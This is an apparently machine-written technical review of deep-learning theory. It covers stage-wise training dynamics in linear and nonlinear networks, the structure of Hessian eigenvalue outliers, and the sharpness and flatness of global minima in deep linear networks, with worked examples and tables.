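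Proofs of the complete training path also exist for diagonal linear networks, in which every layer is a diagonal matrix. These networks learn one coordinate after another, so small initial weights favour sparse vectors instead of low-rank matrices. *Precise Dynamics of Diagonal Linear Networks* (2025) finds that each coordinate stays near zero for a time that is proportional to $\log(1/\alpha)$ and differs between coordinates, then rises within a time that does not depend on $\alpha$. *Gradient Flow Dynamics and Implicit Bias of Diagonal Linear Networks* (2026) extends a 2023 theorem by Scott Pesme and Nicolas Flammarion from special starting directions to generic ones in deep diagonal networks. The final vector minimises a modified version of the sum of absolute values, so a norm still describes which solution training finds in this restricted class.

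### Weight size, width and stopping time

Whether a weight counts as small depends on the network's width. Jacot and colleagues drew the starting weights with variance $w^{-\gamma}$ for hidden layers of width $w$ and measured how far the start is from the nearest saddle and the nearest global minimum. For $\gamma<1$, wide networks start very close to a global minimum and far from every saddle. For $\gamma>1$, they start very close to a saddle and far from every global minimum. A standard deviation of 0.01 corresponds to $\gamma=2$ at width 100, but to the borderline $\gamma=1$ at width 10,000.

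For $\gamma<1$, wide networks are in the lazy regime, where the weights barely move and the low-rank bias disappears. Jacot and colleagues tested this by training networks to complete a 30×30 matrix of rank 1 from a fifth of its entries. In the lazy regime, training produced matrices of almost full rank, which predicted the missing entries no better than zeros would. For $\gamma>1$, the error on the missing entries approached zero. The transition between the two regimes became sharper as the width grew.

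The small initial weights that produce the low-rank bias also slow training. Jacot and colleagues find the same escape times as in the scalar network, so halving the initial weights at depth 4 makes the first plateau four times as long.

Whether the low rank lasts depends on the data. If a low-rank matrix fits the data exactly and training reaches it, training stops there. If the target has full rank, perhaps because of noise, the low rank is temporary. In the diag(3, 1) example at depth 2, the network's matrix stays near zero until about time 2 and is close to diag(3, 0) between times 3 and 5.8. By time 8 it has learned most of the second mode too, and with more training it reaches the full target. Getting a nearly rank-1 matrix therefore requires stopping between times 3 and 5.8. Smaller initial weights or a third layer make this period longer. A penalty on the weights or a preference for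 flat minima can also produce low rank, even without small initial weights.

### The same stages in nonlinear networks

Plateaus separated by sudden drops also appear in nonlinear networks. *Saddle-To-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks* (2025) cites experiments that found several plateaus in deep ReLU networks, both with and without labelled data. According to the paper, earlier theory for deep nonlinear networks had always relied on an equivalence to linear ones. That equivalence holds for smooth activations, which are nearly linear for small signals, but not for ReLU, which has a kink at zero. The paper proves a low-rank bias for the first escape from the origin in ReLU networks. Razin and Cohen had earlier found a similar bias in tensor factorisation, which corresponds to a type of nonlinear network. Gradient descent from small weights tended to find tensors of low rank, using a definition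 of rank for arrays with more than two dimensions.

Rawal and DeWeese (2026), in *A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks*, calculated how long the first plateau lasts for smooth activations such as tanh. In a linear network, gradient flow conserves the difference between the squared norms of neighbouring layers. With an activation $\phi$, this difference drifts at a rate controlled by

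$$z\,\phi'(z)-\phi(z),$$

where $z$ is the input to a hidden unit. The expression is zero for a linear unit and about $-2z^3/3$ for tanh, so the conservation law holds almost exactly while the signals are small. If the first $r$ layers start at scale $\varepsilon$ and the others at scale 1, the escape time is of order 1 for $r=1$, $\log(1/\varepsilon)$ for $r=2$ and $\varepsilon^{-(r-2)}$ for $r\ge3$. The linear formulas therefore carry over, with the number of small layers in place of the depth. All these times are also inversely proportional to the length of the average of $yx$, the correlation between the output and the inputs, which must not be zero.

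Linear networks can learn modes one after another, but this order does not always carry over to nonlinear networks. Rawal and DeWeese studied networks with one output whose target combines several nonlinear features. During the first escape, these features grow together, in proportions that the target and the input covariance fix in advance. A linear network with one output has only one mode to learn, so it cannot show separate stages either.

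The later stages have general explanations but few proofs. Rawal and DeWeese point to *Saddle-to-saddle dynamics explains a simplicity bias across neural network architectures* (2026), by Yedi Zhang, Andrew Saxe and Peter Latham, which covers linear, ReLU, convolutional and attention networks. It describes training as movement between invariant manifolds, which are sets of weights that gradient flow never leaves once it is exactly inside them. The narrow networks that Jacot and colleagues place inside wider ones are an example. *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit* (2025) lists proofs for some linear networks and for two-layer nonlinear networks on specific data. It describes saddle-to-saddle behaviour throughout training as an open problem, especially for deeper networks.

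## From 2018: whether data or depth makes a few eigenvalues large

After training, a neural network's Hessian typically has a few eigenvalues far larger than the rest, most of which are close to zero. Spare hidden units and symmetries explain many of the zeros, but not the gap between the largest eigenvalues and the other nonzero ones. Researchers first attributed this gap to the training data. In 2026, a study of deep linear networks showed that depth alone can also produce a gap.

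Levent Sagun and co-authors described the pattern in small networks from 2016 onwards. They found that the number of outliers usually equals the number of classes, $K$, as Garrod and Keating recount in *Unifying Low Dimensional Observations in Deep Learning* (2024). Vardan Papyan confirmed this in modern networks from 2018, and later found a second group of $K(K-1)$ smaller outliers. With ten classes, there are 10 large outliers and 90 smaller ones. Also in 2018, Guy Gur-Ari, Daniel Roberts and Ethan Dyer found that the gradient soon lies almost entirely in the space spanned by the top $K$ eigenvectors. In 2019, Behrooz Ghorbani and co-authors reported similar spectra across many architectures and datasets.

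Papyan split the Gauss-Newton part of the Hessian into components based on the classes and removed them one at a time. He found that the component built from each class's average gradients produced the $K$ large outliers. Differences between the possible output classes produced the $K(K-1)$ smaller ones, and variation among examples of the same class produced the mass of eigenvalues near zero.

Other researchers traced the large eigenvalues to the covariance of the inputs, and *Depth, Not Data* describes this as the prevailing view. It is exactly right at depth 1, where the Hessian is $\Sigma_x\otimes I$ and its eigenvalues are the input variances along the principal directions, each repeated once per output. Whitening the inputs makes all these eigenvalues 1, so any spread in the eigenvalues of a deeper network with whitened inputs must have another source.

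### Every eigenvalue at a balanced minimum

At a perfect fit with balanced weights and whitened inputs, the layer-sum matrix is $\sum_k (MM^T)^{(L-k)/L}\otimes (M^TM)^{(k-1)/L}$, and its nonzero eigenvalues are those of the Hessian. Every term of the sum has the same eigenvectors, $u_i\otimes v_j$, where $u_i$ is an output singular vector of the target and $v_j$ an input singular vector. The eigenvalues of the terms add up to

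$$\lambda_{ij}=\sum_{k=1}^{L}s_i^{\,2(L-k)/L}\,s_j^{\,2(k-1)/L}.$$

Ghosh, Kwon and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of Deep Linear Networks Beyond the Edge of Stability*, derived the spectrum at this minimum for square layers. When $i=j$, all $L$ terms are equal and the eigenvalue is $Ls_i^{2-2/L}$. The largest eigenvalue of all is the one for the strongest mode paired with itself. When the two strengths differ, the geometric series sums to

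$$\lambda_{ij}=\frac{s_i^2-s_j^2}{s_i^{2/L}-s_j^{2/L}} .$$

Each eigenvalue is the curvature for a weight change that alters the end-to-end matrix along $u_iv_j^T$. This change strengthens or weakens one mode when $i=j$, and sends the input pattern of one mode to the output pattern of another when $i\neq j$. The four eigenvalues for the target $M=\mathrm{diag}(8,1)$ are as follows.

| Pair of modes | Depth 1 | Depth 2 | Depth 3 | Depth 4 |
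|---|---|---|---|---|
| strong with strong | 1 | 16 | 48 | 90.5 |
| strong with weak (two eigenvalues) | 1 | 9 | 21 | 34.5 |
| weak with weak | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

The condition number rises from 1 at depth 1 to 8 at depth 2 and 16 at depth 3. Data and depth both contribute to this spread. At depth 1, the target does not affect the curvature. If both modes had strength 1, all four eigenvalues would equal $L$.

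The factor $L$ comes from the interaction between layers. At depth 3, the largest eigenvalue of each layer's diagonal block is 16. A change that strengthens the strong mode equally in all three layers has three times that curvature, because the layers' effects on the output add up.

The formula also covers directions that carry no mode, with $0^0$ read as 1. If $s_j=0$ and $s_i$ is positive, only the first layer contributes, and the eigenvalue is $s_i^{2-2/L}$. The input pattern $v_j$ never reaches the later layers, so changing them doesn't affect the network's response to it. Similarly, only the last layer can send a learned mode's signal to an unused output direction. If both directions are unused, the eigenvalue is zero at depth 2 or more.

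Ghosh and colleagues' list has additional terms involving $\alpha$, the size of the starting weights. In one of their initializations, the last layer is zero and the others are $\alpha$ times the identity, so the unused directions keep weights of size $\alpha$ in all layers but the last. These terms tend to $s_i^{2-2/L}$ as $\alpha$ shrinks.

A target with $K$ modes has $K^2$ pairs of modes, the same as Papyan's total number of outliers. The resemblance is incomplete because the $K$ pairs with $i=j$ do not necessarily have the largest eigenvalues. In the table, for example, the weak mode paired with itself has a smaller eigenvalue than either mixed pair.

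### Two clusters from perfectly even data

*Depth, Not Data* (Shenyang Deng and co-authors, February 2026) removes the unevenness in the data to isolate the effect of depth. The inputs are whitened, and the target has $r$ modes, all of strength 1. Gradient descent starts from balanced weights whose singular vectors match the target's. After training, the formula gives three possible eigenvalues.

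| Input and output directions | Layers that contribute | Eigenvalue | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| both carry a mode | all | $L$ | $r^2$ |
| one carries a mode | one | 1 | $r(d_0+d_L-2r)$ |
| neither carries a mode | none | 0 | $(d_0-r)(d_L-r)$ |

These are the eigenvalues of the layer-sum matrix, and the full Hessian has additional zero eigenvalues. The ratio between the two nonzero clusters is exactly $L$. While the network still has error, the residual part shifts the eigenvalues slightly, but this shift shrinks exponentially with the number of training steps.

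In the main simulation, a network with 10 inputs, two hidden layers of 20 units and 16 outputs learned a target of rank 4. After training, its Hessian had 16 eigenvalues near 3 and 72 near 1. The other 832 of its 920 eigenvalues, one for each weight, were close to zero.

The theorem tolerates some variation in the singular values. In terms of mode strengths, the clusters stay apart if the strongest mode is less than

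$$L^{L/(2(L-1))}$$

times as strong as the weakest. This limit is 2 at depth 2, about 2.3 at depth 3 and 3.6 at depth 10. A target with strengths 8 and 1 is well outside it. Adding a row and a column of zeros to $\mathrm{diag}(8,1)$ gives the nonzero eigenvalues 48, 21, 21, 16, 16, 3, 1 and 1 at depth 3. The strong mode paired with an unused direction has eigenvalue 16, well above the 3 of the weak mode paired with itself, so the two clusters overlap.

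Deng and co-authors repeated the experiment with a tanh activation after each layer and changed nothing else. At depths from 2 to 7, the ratio between the average eigenvalues of the two clusters again followed $L$. The effect therefore does not require a linear network, although this test still used whitened inputs and evenly strong modes.

The result proves that a gap can arise without uneven data, but the data still determine much of the spectrum. The rank of the target sets the number of large eigenvalues. If the target is square and has full rank, the second cluster is empty and every nonzero eigenvalue equals $L$. Depth alone gives a fairly small gap. At depth 7, the ratio between the two clusters is 7, whereas two modes whose strengths differ by a factor of 10 give eigenvalues that differ by a factor of 52.

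### The largest class and uneven inputs

Five months later, Singh, Monzio Compagnoni and Orvieto (2026), in *How the Hessian-Spectrum of Neural Networks Depends on Data*, studied how the inputs and labels affect the spectrum. (This is Jasraj Singh, not the Sidak Pal Singh who led the 2021 work on the Hessian's rank.) The paper considers classification with the squared loss and one-hot labels, which are vectors with a 1 for the example's class and zeros elsewhere.

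With such labels, $YY^T/n$ is a diagonal matrix that contains each class's share of the examples. If the inputs are whitened and the network fits the labels exactly, then $WW^T=YY^T/n$, so the mode strengths are the square roots of the class shares. Writing $p$ for the largest share, the sharpness at a balanced minimum is

$$L\,p^{\,1-1/L}.$$

At depth 4, ten equally large classes give a sharpness of 0.71. The sharpness rises to 2.38 if one class contains half the examples, and to 3.70 if that class contains 90 per cent. When no linear function fits the labels exactly, the formula gives an upper bound.

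The formula depends on the class shares but not on the number of examples. Jasraj Singh and colleagues point out that this disagrees with experiments by Jeremy Cohen and co-authors (2021), in which sharpness grew with the size of the dataset. Cohen's group also observed lower peak sharpness on simpler datasets, yet a dataset dominated by one class is easy to learn and has sharper balanced solutions. The formula describes the end point of training, so the optimiser's path might explain the difference.

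Depth does not always increase the sharpness. If every input direction has variance $\sigma^2$, the formula becomes $L\,\sigma^{2/L}p^{1-1/L}$, which increases with depth only when $L>\ln(\sigma^2/p)$. With $\sigma^2=1$ and $p=0.2$, the sharpness increases from depth 2 onwards. With $\sigma^2=100$ and the same $p$, it falls from 8.9 at depth 2 to 3.4 at depth 6 before rising again.

For inputs of unequal variance, the study proves only bounds. If $\tau$ is the largest input variance, the top eigenvalue of the Gauss-Newton part at balanced weights lies between

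$$\tau\,s_1^{2-2/L} \qquad\text{and}\qquad L\,\tau\,s_1^{2-2/L}.$$

Where it falls depends on how the inputs line up with the target. Suppose the principal directions of the inputs are the singular vectors $v_j$, with variances $\tau_j$. Then each eigenvalue is $\tau_j\lambda_{ij}$. For the target $\mathrm{diag}(8,1)$ at depth 3, this gives the following values.

| Variance of the strong mode's input | Variance of the weak mode's input | Eigenvalues |
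|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 48, 21, 21, 3 |
| 100 | 1 | 4,800, 2,100, 21, 3 |
| 1 | 100 | 2,100, 300, 48, 21 |

When the largest variance is 100, the bounds on the top eigenvalue are 1,600 and 4,800. The top eigenvalue reaches the upper bound if the most variable input belongs to the strong mode. If that input belongs to the weak mode, the top eigenvalue is much closer to the lower bound and exceeds it by much less than a factor of $L$.

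Jasraj Singh and colleagues compared these bounds with the sharpness of least-squares solutions for image datasets. The lower bound was tight for the original, highly uneven inputs, and the upper bound was tight for whitened ones. This is probably because least squares divides by the input variance, so the most variable directions tend to get small coefficients. These tests used depth 2, where the bounds differ by only a factor of 2, so they give little evidence of how much of the depth effect would remain in a deeper network.

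For whitened inputs at depth 2, the largest eigenvalue of the Gauss-Newton part is the sum of the two layers' largest squared singular values. An earlier 2026 analysis by Sidak Pal Singh and co-authors gave the larger of the two values. For the target $\mathrm{diag}(8,1)$ with balanced weights, the sum is 16, while the earlier formula gives 8. Jasraj Singh and colleagues suspect that the earlier analysis left out the blocks of the Hessian that link different layers. In their experiments on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, the measured sharpness approached the sum as training progressed.

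To test the effect of class sizes, they trained networks of depth 4 and width 64 on 5,000 images from each dataset and varied the share of one class. With whitened inputs and balanced starting weights, the measured sharpness increased with that share, as the formula predicts. They then dropped the assumptions one at a time.

- **Ordinary random starting weights** left the prediction intact. Sharpness still increased with the largest class share.
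- **A tanh activation** changed the values slightly but not the trend.
- **Raw inputs** broke the prediction immediately. Sharpness no longer varied consistently with the class share.

The last case is the closest to normal practice, so the class-share formula should not be relied on for unprocessed images. Changing only the geometry of the inputs made the formula's prediction fail, which supports the broader claim that data matter. ICML lists the paper under a narrower title, *How the Hessian-Spectrum of Linear Networks Depends on Data*, which matches its theorems more closely.

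### Why the papers count different numbers of eigenvalues

The two 2026 studies give different formulas for the number of nonzero eigenvalues at a balanced minimum. With whitened inputs that vary in all $d_0$ directions, the layer-sum matrix gives $r(d_0+d_L-r)$, where $r$ is the rank of the target. The table compares this count with the published statements for two networks.

| Statement | Formula | Widths 10, 20, 20, 5 and rank 5 | Widths 10, 20, 20, 16 and rank 4 |
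|---|---|---|---|
| Layer-sum matrix | $r(d_0+d_L-r)$ | 50 | 88 |
| *Depth, Not Data*, main theorem | $r(\min(d_0,d_L)+d_L-r)$ | 25 | 88 |
| *Depth, Not Data*, figure captions | $d_0d_L$ | 50 | 160 |
| Jasraj Singh and colleagues, deep networks | at most the smallest width squared | 25 | 100 |

The main theorem of *Depth, Not Data* assumes that the inputs vary in only $\min(d_0,d_L)$ directions. An input direction that never varies has no curvature, so the lower count of 25 is correct under that assumption. The appendix proof uses $d_0$ and agrees with the layer-sum matrix. The captions are correct only when the target has the largest rank its shape allows, because then every pair of directions includes at least one mode.

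The deep-network theorem of Jasraj Singh and colleagues includes pairs of modes but omits pairs of a mode and an unused direction. For a wide network with 3,072 inputs and ten outputs, the theorem gives at most 100 nonzero eigenvalues, but the layer-sum matrix has 30,720 if the inputs and the target have full rank. The omission does not affect their formula for the sharpness and would not show in their plots of the ten largest eigenvalues. With ten modes, 19 pairs include the strongest mode, and the eigenvalues of these pairs are all at least as large as any that the theorem omits.

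### Repeated eigenvalues from symmetry

Symmetry can also explain why eigenvalues form groups. If a rotation of weight space leaves the Hessian unchanged, it turns every eigenvector into an eigenvector with the same eigenvalue. If the two vectors do not lie on the same line, that eigenvalue occurs at least twice. A slight change that breaks the symmetry splits the repeated eigenvalues into a cluster of nearby ones.

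For example, in a deep linear network of depth 3 with target $\mathrm{diag}(1,1)$, any rotation of the two input directions or the two output directions leaves the layer-sum matrix unchanged, and all four of its eigenvalues are 3. Changing the target to $\mathrm{diag}(1.1,1)$ breaks most of this symmetry, and the eigenvalues become 3.41, 3.20, 3.20 and 3.

In October 2026, Arjevani's *Eigenvalues of the Hessian in Deep Learning* developed this idea for nonlinear networks. The method compares a trained network with a nearby, more symmetric configuration, which may have a slightly different architecture or data distribution. The Hessian's symmetries at that configuration come from the network's derivatives and the data distribution together, and they can exist even when no rescaling or reordering of the hidden units leaves the weights unchanged.

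One of the main examples is a ReLU network of depth 3 that classifies points from $k$ Gaussian clouds with random centres. Replacing the centres with nearby perpendicular ones makes the problem symmetric, and the Hessian at a global minimum then has an eigenvalue of multiplicity $k-1$. Restoring the random centres splits this eigenvalue into $k-1$ separate outliers. This would explain why the number of outliers grows with the number of classes.

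Arjevani also lists observations that earlier explanations do not cover. The pattern appears even in very small networks, while theories based on random matrices usually assume large ones. Many eigenvalues remain near zero even when there are more examples than weights. In a regression problem with a single output, the number of outliers grows in proportion to the input dimension, so it cannot depend on the number of classes.

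Symmetry determines how often an eigenvalue repeats, but not how large it is. In the linear example, symmetry makes the four eigenvalues equal, and their value, 3, comes from the depth. The detailed analysis covers ReLU networks of depth 3 on synthetic data, and a shorter one covers simplified convolutional, graph and transformer models. For MNIST, the symmetry is only approximate. The eigenvalues for a network's last layers form narrow bands under a distance between weights that respects the symmetry, and spread into clusters under the usual distance.

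### What would separate the explanations in nonlinear networks

The explanations are compatible, and each predicts a different response to a change in the network or the data.

| Explanation | What it accounts for | What should change the spectrum |
|---|---|---|
| Depth | a gap of size $L$ when the data are even | adding layers while keeping the data fixed |
| Class structure | the number of outliers in classification, and higher sharpness when one class dominates | changing the number or sizes of the classes |
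| Uneven inputs | large eigenvalues along highly variable input directions | whitening the inputs |
| Symmetry | repeated eigenvalues and how they split | breaking a known symmetry at fixed depth |

Measurements of individual layers are evidence against depth being the only cause. Garrod and Keating cite work by Adepu Sankar and co-authors, who found that the Hessian of a single layer has largely the same outliers and mass near zero as the full Hessian. In the even-data setting of *Depth, Not Data*, all the nonzero eigenvalues of a single layer's block equal 1, and the cluster of larger eigenvalues appears only when the layers combine. Outliers within one layer therefore need another explanation, such as classes, uneven inputs or a broken symmetry.

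A more direct test would be to train nonlinear networks of several depths on raw and whitened versions of the same data, and compare the full Hessian with its single-layer blocks. If depth is the main cause, the largest eigenvalue of the full Hessian should grow relative to those of the blocks roughly in proportion to $L$, even on raw inputs. If uneven inputs are the main cause, whitening should shrink the gap inside each block at every depth. The tanh experiments in the two 2026 studies cannot show which is the main cause, because both used whitened inputs and varied only the depth in one case and the class shares in the other.

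## From 2020: how sharp the minima are and what the flattest ones have in common

The eigenvalue formulas for balanced weights apply to only a small subset of the global minima. Other minima compute the same function and can be far sharper.

Let $a$ and $b$ be the weights of the scalar network of depth 2 with target 1. Every perfect fit satisfies $ab=1$ and has sharpness $a^2+b^2$. The sharpness is 2 at $a=b=1$ and 16.06 at $a=4$, $b=1/4$. It grows without limit further along the hyperbola, although the network computes $f(x)=x$ at every point on it. The layers of a matrix network can also be rescaled without changing the function it computes.

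At depth $L$ and target $m$, the sharpness of a scalar network at a perfect fit is

$$m^2\sum_{i=1}^L \frac{1}{w_i^2}.$$

The product of the weights is fixed, so by the inequality between arithmetic and geometric means, this sum is smallest when all the weights have the same absolute value. Its smallest value is $L\,|m|^{2-2/L}$, and each connected component of the set of global minima contains exactly one point where the sum takes this value.

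Mulayoff and Michaeli showed that plotting the loss along the straight line between two minima, a common way to compare them, can mislead. On the line from $(1,1)$ to $(4,1/4)$, the curvature is about 0.53 at both ends, although one minimum is eight times as sharp as the other. The curvatures at the two ends always match in a scalar network of depth 2. In ReLU networks trained to remove noise from MNIST digits, the flatter minimum looked like the sharper one along the connecting line in all 16 pairs they compared.

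### A lower bound set by the strongest mode

For matrices, the lower bound depends only on the depth and on $s_1$, the largest singular value of the target. Mulayoff and Michaeli proved in 2020 that every global minimum satisfies

$$\lambda_{\max} \ge L\,s_1^{\,2-2/L},$$

if the inputs are whitened and no hidden layer is narrower than both the input and the output. Balanced minima attain the bound. For the target $\mathrm{diag}(8,1)$, no global minimum has a sharpness below 16 at depth 2 or below 48 at depth 3.

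The argument is short if we test the curvature in one well-chosen direction. Let $u$ and $v$ be the output and input singular vectors of the strongest mode. The largest eigenvalue of the layer-sum matrix is at least the value of its quadratic form at $v\otimes u$, which is

$$\sum_{k=1}^L \alpha_k^2\beta_k^2, \qquad \alpha_k=\lVert A_k^Tu\rVert,\quad \beta_k=\lVert B_kv\rVert .$$

The number $\beta_k$ is the size of the signal $v$ when it reaches layer $k$, and $\alpha_k$ measures how strongly the later layers pass a signal on to the output direction $u$. The inequality of the means bounds the sum from below by $L\prod_k(\alpha_k\beta_k)^{2/L}$. Since $\alpha_L=\beta_1=1$, we can regroup the product into the $L-1$ pairs $\alpha_k\beta_{k+1}$. Each pair is at least $s_1$, because $A_kB_{k+1}=M$ and therefore

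$$\alpha_k\beta_{k+1}\ge u^TA_kB_{k+1}v = u^TMv = s_1 .$$

Multiplying the pairs gives the bound.

Mulayoff and Michaeli's own proof bounds the curvature in every direction and then maximises over directions. It also gives a lower bound for unwhitened inputs. They conjecture that some minimum always attains this bound, which in general has no closed form.

For large $L$, the bound grows roughly in proportion to depth. In the paper's denoising experiment with ReLU networks of several depths, each trained with a range of step sizes, the lowest sharpness for each depth also increased roughly linearly.

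### A path for the strongest signal

At a flattest minimum, both inequalities in the argument must hold with equality, and the conditions for equality determine how the layers treat the strongest signal. Equality of the means requires $\alpha_k\beta_k$ to be the same for every layer. Together with $\alpha_k\beta_{k+1}=s_1$, this gives

$$\beta_{k+1} = s_1^{1/L}\,\beta_k ,$$

so every layer amplifies the signal $v$ by the same factor. With $s_1=8$ and three layers, the signal doubles at each step.

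The inequality for each pair is an equality only if $A_k^Tu$ and $B_{k+1}v$ point in the same direction. Every layer then has $s_1^{1/L}$ as a singular value, and its left singular vector for that value is the next layer's right singular vector for the same value. Mulayoff and Michaeli describe this as a distinct path through the network for the signal with the largest overall gain.

Other signals have more freedom. They can grow more than $v$ in the early layers if later layers shrink them again, but only up to a point. Testing the curvature with any other unit input $v'$ in place of $v$ gives

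$$\lVert B_kv'\rVert \le \sqrt{L}\,s_1^{(k-1)/L}.$$

At the flattest minima, therefore, no signal can grow over the first $k-1$ layers by more than $\sqrt L$ times as much as the strongest one, a limit that sharper minima don't have.

For a minimum to be one of the flattest, it is enough that every layer's largest singular value is $s_1^{1/L}$. Balanced minima meet this condition, and so do many others. Even so, the flattest minima form a set of measure zero among the global minima.

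Mulayoff and Michaeli looked for the same pattern in nonlinear networks by training six-layer ReLU networks on the denoising task, with four random starts for each of two optimisers. Stochastic gradient descent with large steps reached minima about six times flatter than Adam did with small steps. The largest gain from the input to each intermediate layer was moderate in the flatter networks and much higher in the sharper ones. This agrees with the theory, but the flatter and sharper networks were trained with different optimisers, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of flatness.

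### The sharpness of every global minimum

Mulayoff and Michaeli knew the smallest possible sharpness but thought it intractable to find a closed formula for the sharpness of an arbitrary global minimum. Kamber and Parhi gave one in 2025, in a paper they revised in 2026:

$$\lambda_{\max} = \sigma_{\max}\!\left(\sum_{k=1}^L B_k^TB_k\otimes A_kA_k^T\right),$$

where $\sigma_{\max}$ denotes the largest singular value. The proof starts from the second derivative at a perfect fit, which is $\lVert\sum_kA_kV_kB_k\rVert_F^2$. Its maximum over all weight changes of unit length is the largest eigenvalue of $J^TJ$, which $JJ^T$ shares.

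The matrix in the formula is the layer-sum matrix, which Mulayoff and Michaeli had already used in their proof. For most networks, the formula replaces one eigenvalue problem with a smaller one, so it is a closed form only in a loose sense. The formula becomes much simpler in two special cases.

At depth 2 the sum is $I\otimes W_2W_2^T + W_1^TW_1\otimes I$. Its eigenvalues are all the sums of one eigenvalue of $W_2W_2^T$ and one of $W_1^TW_1$, so

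$$\lambda_{\max} = \sigma_{\max}(W_1)^2+\sigma_{\max}(W_2)^2 .$$

The largest singular value of a matrix is also called its spectral norm. The product of the two spectral norms is at least $s_1$, so a minimum is flattest exactly when both equal $\sqrt{s_1}$.

The other special case is a network with one input, one output and hidden layers of any width. Each $A_k$ is then a row and each $B_k$ is a column, and the sharpness is $\sum_k\lVert A_k\rVert^2\lVert B_k\rVert^2$. A minimum of this network is flattest exactly when $\lVert A_k\rVert\lVert B_k\rVert=|m|^{1-1/L}$ for every layer $k$.

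In general, the terms of the layer-sum matrix may have different top eigenvectors. Adding up their largest eigenvalues then gives only an upper bound,

$$\lambda_{\max}\le\sum_{k=1}^L\sigma_{\max}(A_k)^2\,\sigma_{\max}(B_k)^2 .$$

If $\sigma_{\max}(A_k)\,\sigma_{\max}(B_k)=s_1^{1-1/L}$ for all $k$, this upper bound meets the lower bound and the minimum is flattest. Kamber and Parhi show that the condition is not necessary, with an example that the language model Claude Fable 5 suggested. The target is $\mathrm{diag}(1,\,1/10)$ and the three layers are

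$$W_1=\mathrm{diag}(1,\,11/10),\quad W_2=\mathrm{diag}(1,\,2/11),\quad W_3=\mathrm{diag}(1,\,1/2).$$

The eigenvalues of the layer-sum matrix are 3, 2.25, 1.26 and 0.35, so the sharpness is 3, the smallest possible value. The upper bound is 3.21. The first layer amplifies the weak signal by 1.1, more than the strong one, so the sufficient condition of Mulayoff and Michaeli fails here as well.

### Are the flattest minima balanced?

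Ghosh and colleagues state that balanced minima correspond to the flattest minima in deep linear networks. Their proof treats each mode separately, with its own scalar loss. The equivalence is correct for a single mode, because the flattest minima of a scalar network are those whose weights have equal absolute values.

It fails for matrices with several modes. Kamber and Parhi take the target $M=\mathrm{diag}(11,2,1)$ at depth 2 and factorise it as

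$$W_2=\mathrm{diag}(\sqrt{11},\,2/3,\,1), \qquad W_1=\mathrm{diag}(\sqrt{11},\,3,\,1).$$

Both layers have spectral norm $\sqrt{11}$, so the sharpness is $11+11=22$, the smallest possible. But the layers are not balanced, because they split the mode of strength 2 into factors of 2/3 and 3 instead of two factors of $\sqrt2$. Sharpness is the largest Hessian eigenvalue, and the strongest mode determines it here, so the factors of the second mode can be any two positive numbers with product 2 without changing the sharpness, as long as neither exceeds $\sqrt{11}\approx3.32$.

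Every balanced minimum is a flattest minimum, but an optimiser that settles at a flattest minimum has not necessarily balanced the weaker modes.

### Trace and scaled trace

The answer changes if flatness means something other than a small top eigenvalue. A common alternative is the trace of the Hessian, the sum of all its eigenvalues. At a perfect fit of depth 2 it is

$$d_0\lVert W_2\rVert_F^2+d_L\lVert W_1\rVert_F^2 .$$

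The two factors arise because changing the first layer affects the response to each of the $d_0$ inputs, and changing the last layer affects each of the $d_L$ outputs. The scaled trace omits these factors. *Flat minima generalize for low-rank matrix recovery* (Ding, Drusvyatskiy and colleagues, 2022) introduced it for matrix factorisation. Kamber and Parhi, who compare the measures, report that paper's result that the scaled trace is smallest exactly at the balanced minima. There it equals twice the nuclear norm of the target.

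The table applies the three measures to the two factorisations of $\mathrm{diag}(11,2,1)$.

| Measure | Formula at depth 2 | Balanced layers | Kamber and Parhi's layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest eigenvalue | $\sigma_{\max}(W_1)^2+\sigma_{\max}(W_2)^2$ | 22 | 22 |
| Trace | $d_0\lVert W_2\rVert_F^2+d_L\lVert W_1\rVert_F^2$ | 84 | 100.3 |
| Scaled trace | $\lVert W_2\rVert_F^2+\lVert W_1\rVert_F^2$ | 28 | 33.4 |

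Here the trace and the scaled trace agree because the target is square. With unequal numbers of inputs and outputs, the trace is smallest when $d_0W_2^TW_2=d_LW_1W_1^T$, which is not the condition for balance. For example, a network with 100 inputs, one hidden unit, one output and a target of length 1 has a trace of 101 and a sharpness of 2 when its layers are balanced. Its lowest possible trace is 20, reached when the first layer has length $\sqrt{10}$ and the last weight is $\sqrt{0.1}$, but the sharpness there is 10.1, about five times the balanced value.

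From depth 3 onwards, the trace does not favour balanced layers even for square targets. At a perfect fit it is $\sum_k\lVert A_k\rVert_F^2\lVert B_k\rVert_F^2$, and the regrouping used for the largest eigenvalue works again. The product of two Frobenius norms is at least the nuclear norm $\lVert\cdot\rVert_*$ of the product of the matrices, so

$$\mathrm{tr}\,H\ \ge\ L\,(d_0d_L)^{1/L}\,\lVert M\rVert_*^{\,2-2/L}.$$

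Equality requires the first and last layers to have singular values proportional to the square roots of the mode strengths, and each middle layer to amplify all the modes equally. For the target $\mathrm{diag}(8,1)$ at depth 3, the balanced layers are all $\mathrm{diag}(2,1)$, and the Hessian has a trace of 93 and a sharpness of 48. The trace is lowest, at 89.2, when the outer layers are about $\mathrm{diag}(2.20,\,0.78)$ and the middle layer is about 1.65 times the identity. The sharpness there is slightly higher, at 49.9.

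### Beyond the second derivative

Any measure built from the Hessian ignores how the loss grows at higher orders. Josz (2025), in *On the geometry of flat minima*, gives the example

$$f(x_1,x_2)=x_2^2+x_1^2x_2^4 .$$

Its global minima are the points $(x_1,0)$, and the Hessian has eigenvalues 2 and 0 at all of them. But the loss rises faster around some minima than others. Moving $x_2$ from 0 to 0.1 raises the loss to 0.01 when $x_1=0$ and to 0.02 when $x_1=10$.

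Josz proposes comparing the flatness of points by the largest change in the loss within a small distance. For a wide class of functions, this is equivalent to comparing their distances to neighbouring level sets, with flatter points being farther away. By this measure the origin is the only flat minimum in the example. The definition also applies where the Hessian does not exist, as at some global minima of ReLU networks. Another proposal is to measure flatness by the volume of the region where the loss stays low, but this fails even for the scalar network, because the region where $(w_1w_2-1)^2$ is below a given tolerance has infinite area.

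For smooth losses, Josz's measure refines the largest eigenvalue as a measure of flatness. A minimum can be flat in his sense only if no nearby point with the same loss has a smaller largest eigenvalue. For matrix factorisation at depth 2, he finds that the flat minima are exactly those where both factors have spectral norm $\sqrt{s_1}$. The unbalanced factors of $\mathrm{diag}(11,2,1)$ are therefore still flat, so flatness is not equivalent to balance even under a measure that goes beyond second order.

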